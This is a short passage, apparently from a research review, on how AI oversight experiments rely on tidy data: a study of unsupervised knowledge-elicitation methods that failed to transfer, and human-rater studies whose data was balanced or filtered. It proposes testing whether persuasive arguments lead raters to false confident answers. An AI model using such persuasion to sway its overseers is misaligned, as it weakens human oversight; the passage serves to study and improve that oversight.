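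Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many predictors and mixing unsupervised methods with training on easy examples. Each helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. The tests left out methods that retrain the whole model, and the mixture of arithmetic and politics was so artificial that some methods just learned to tell the two sources apart. The study is strong evidence that good results on tidy data can fail to transfer, but it cannot show how often this would happen on a real task. The researchers also warn that on a real task nobody would have the labels needed to notice the failure.

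Many experiments on human raters use similarly tidy data. Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers, as did Palod and colleagues in their study of explanations. QuALITY's makers discarded unclear questions, and TASTE kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident. An experimenter could reverse these choices, for example by making nine in ten answers correct or by restoring the discarded questions. If unclear questions were included, raters would need separate options for "no clear answer" and "unsure". The experimenter could then count how often a persuasive argument led raters to choose a definite answer anyway.
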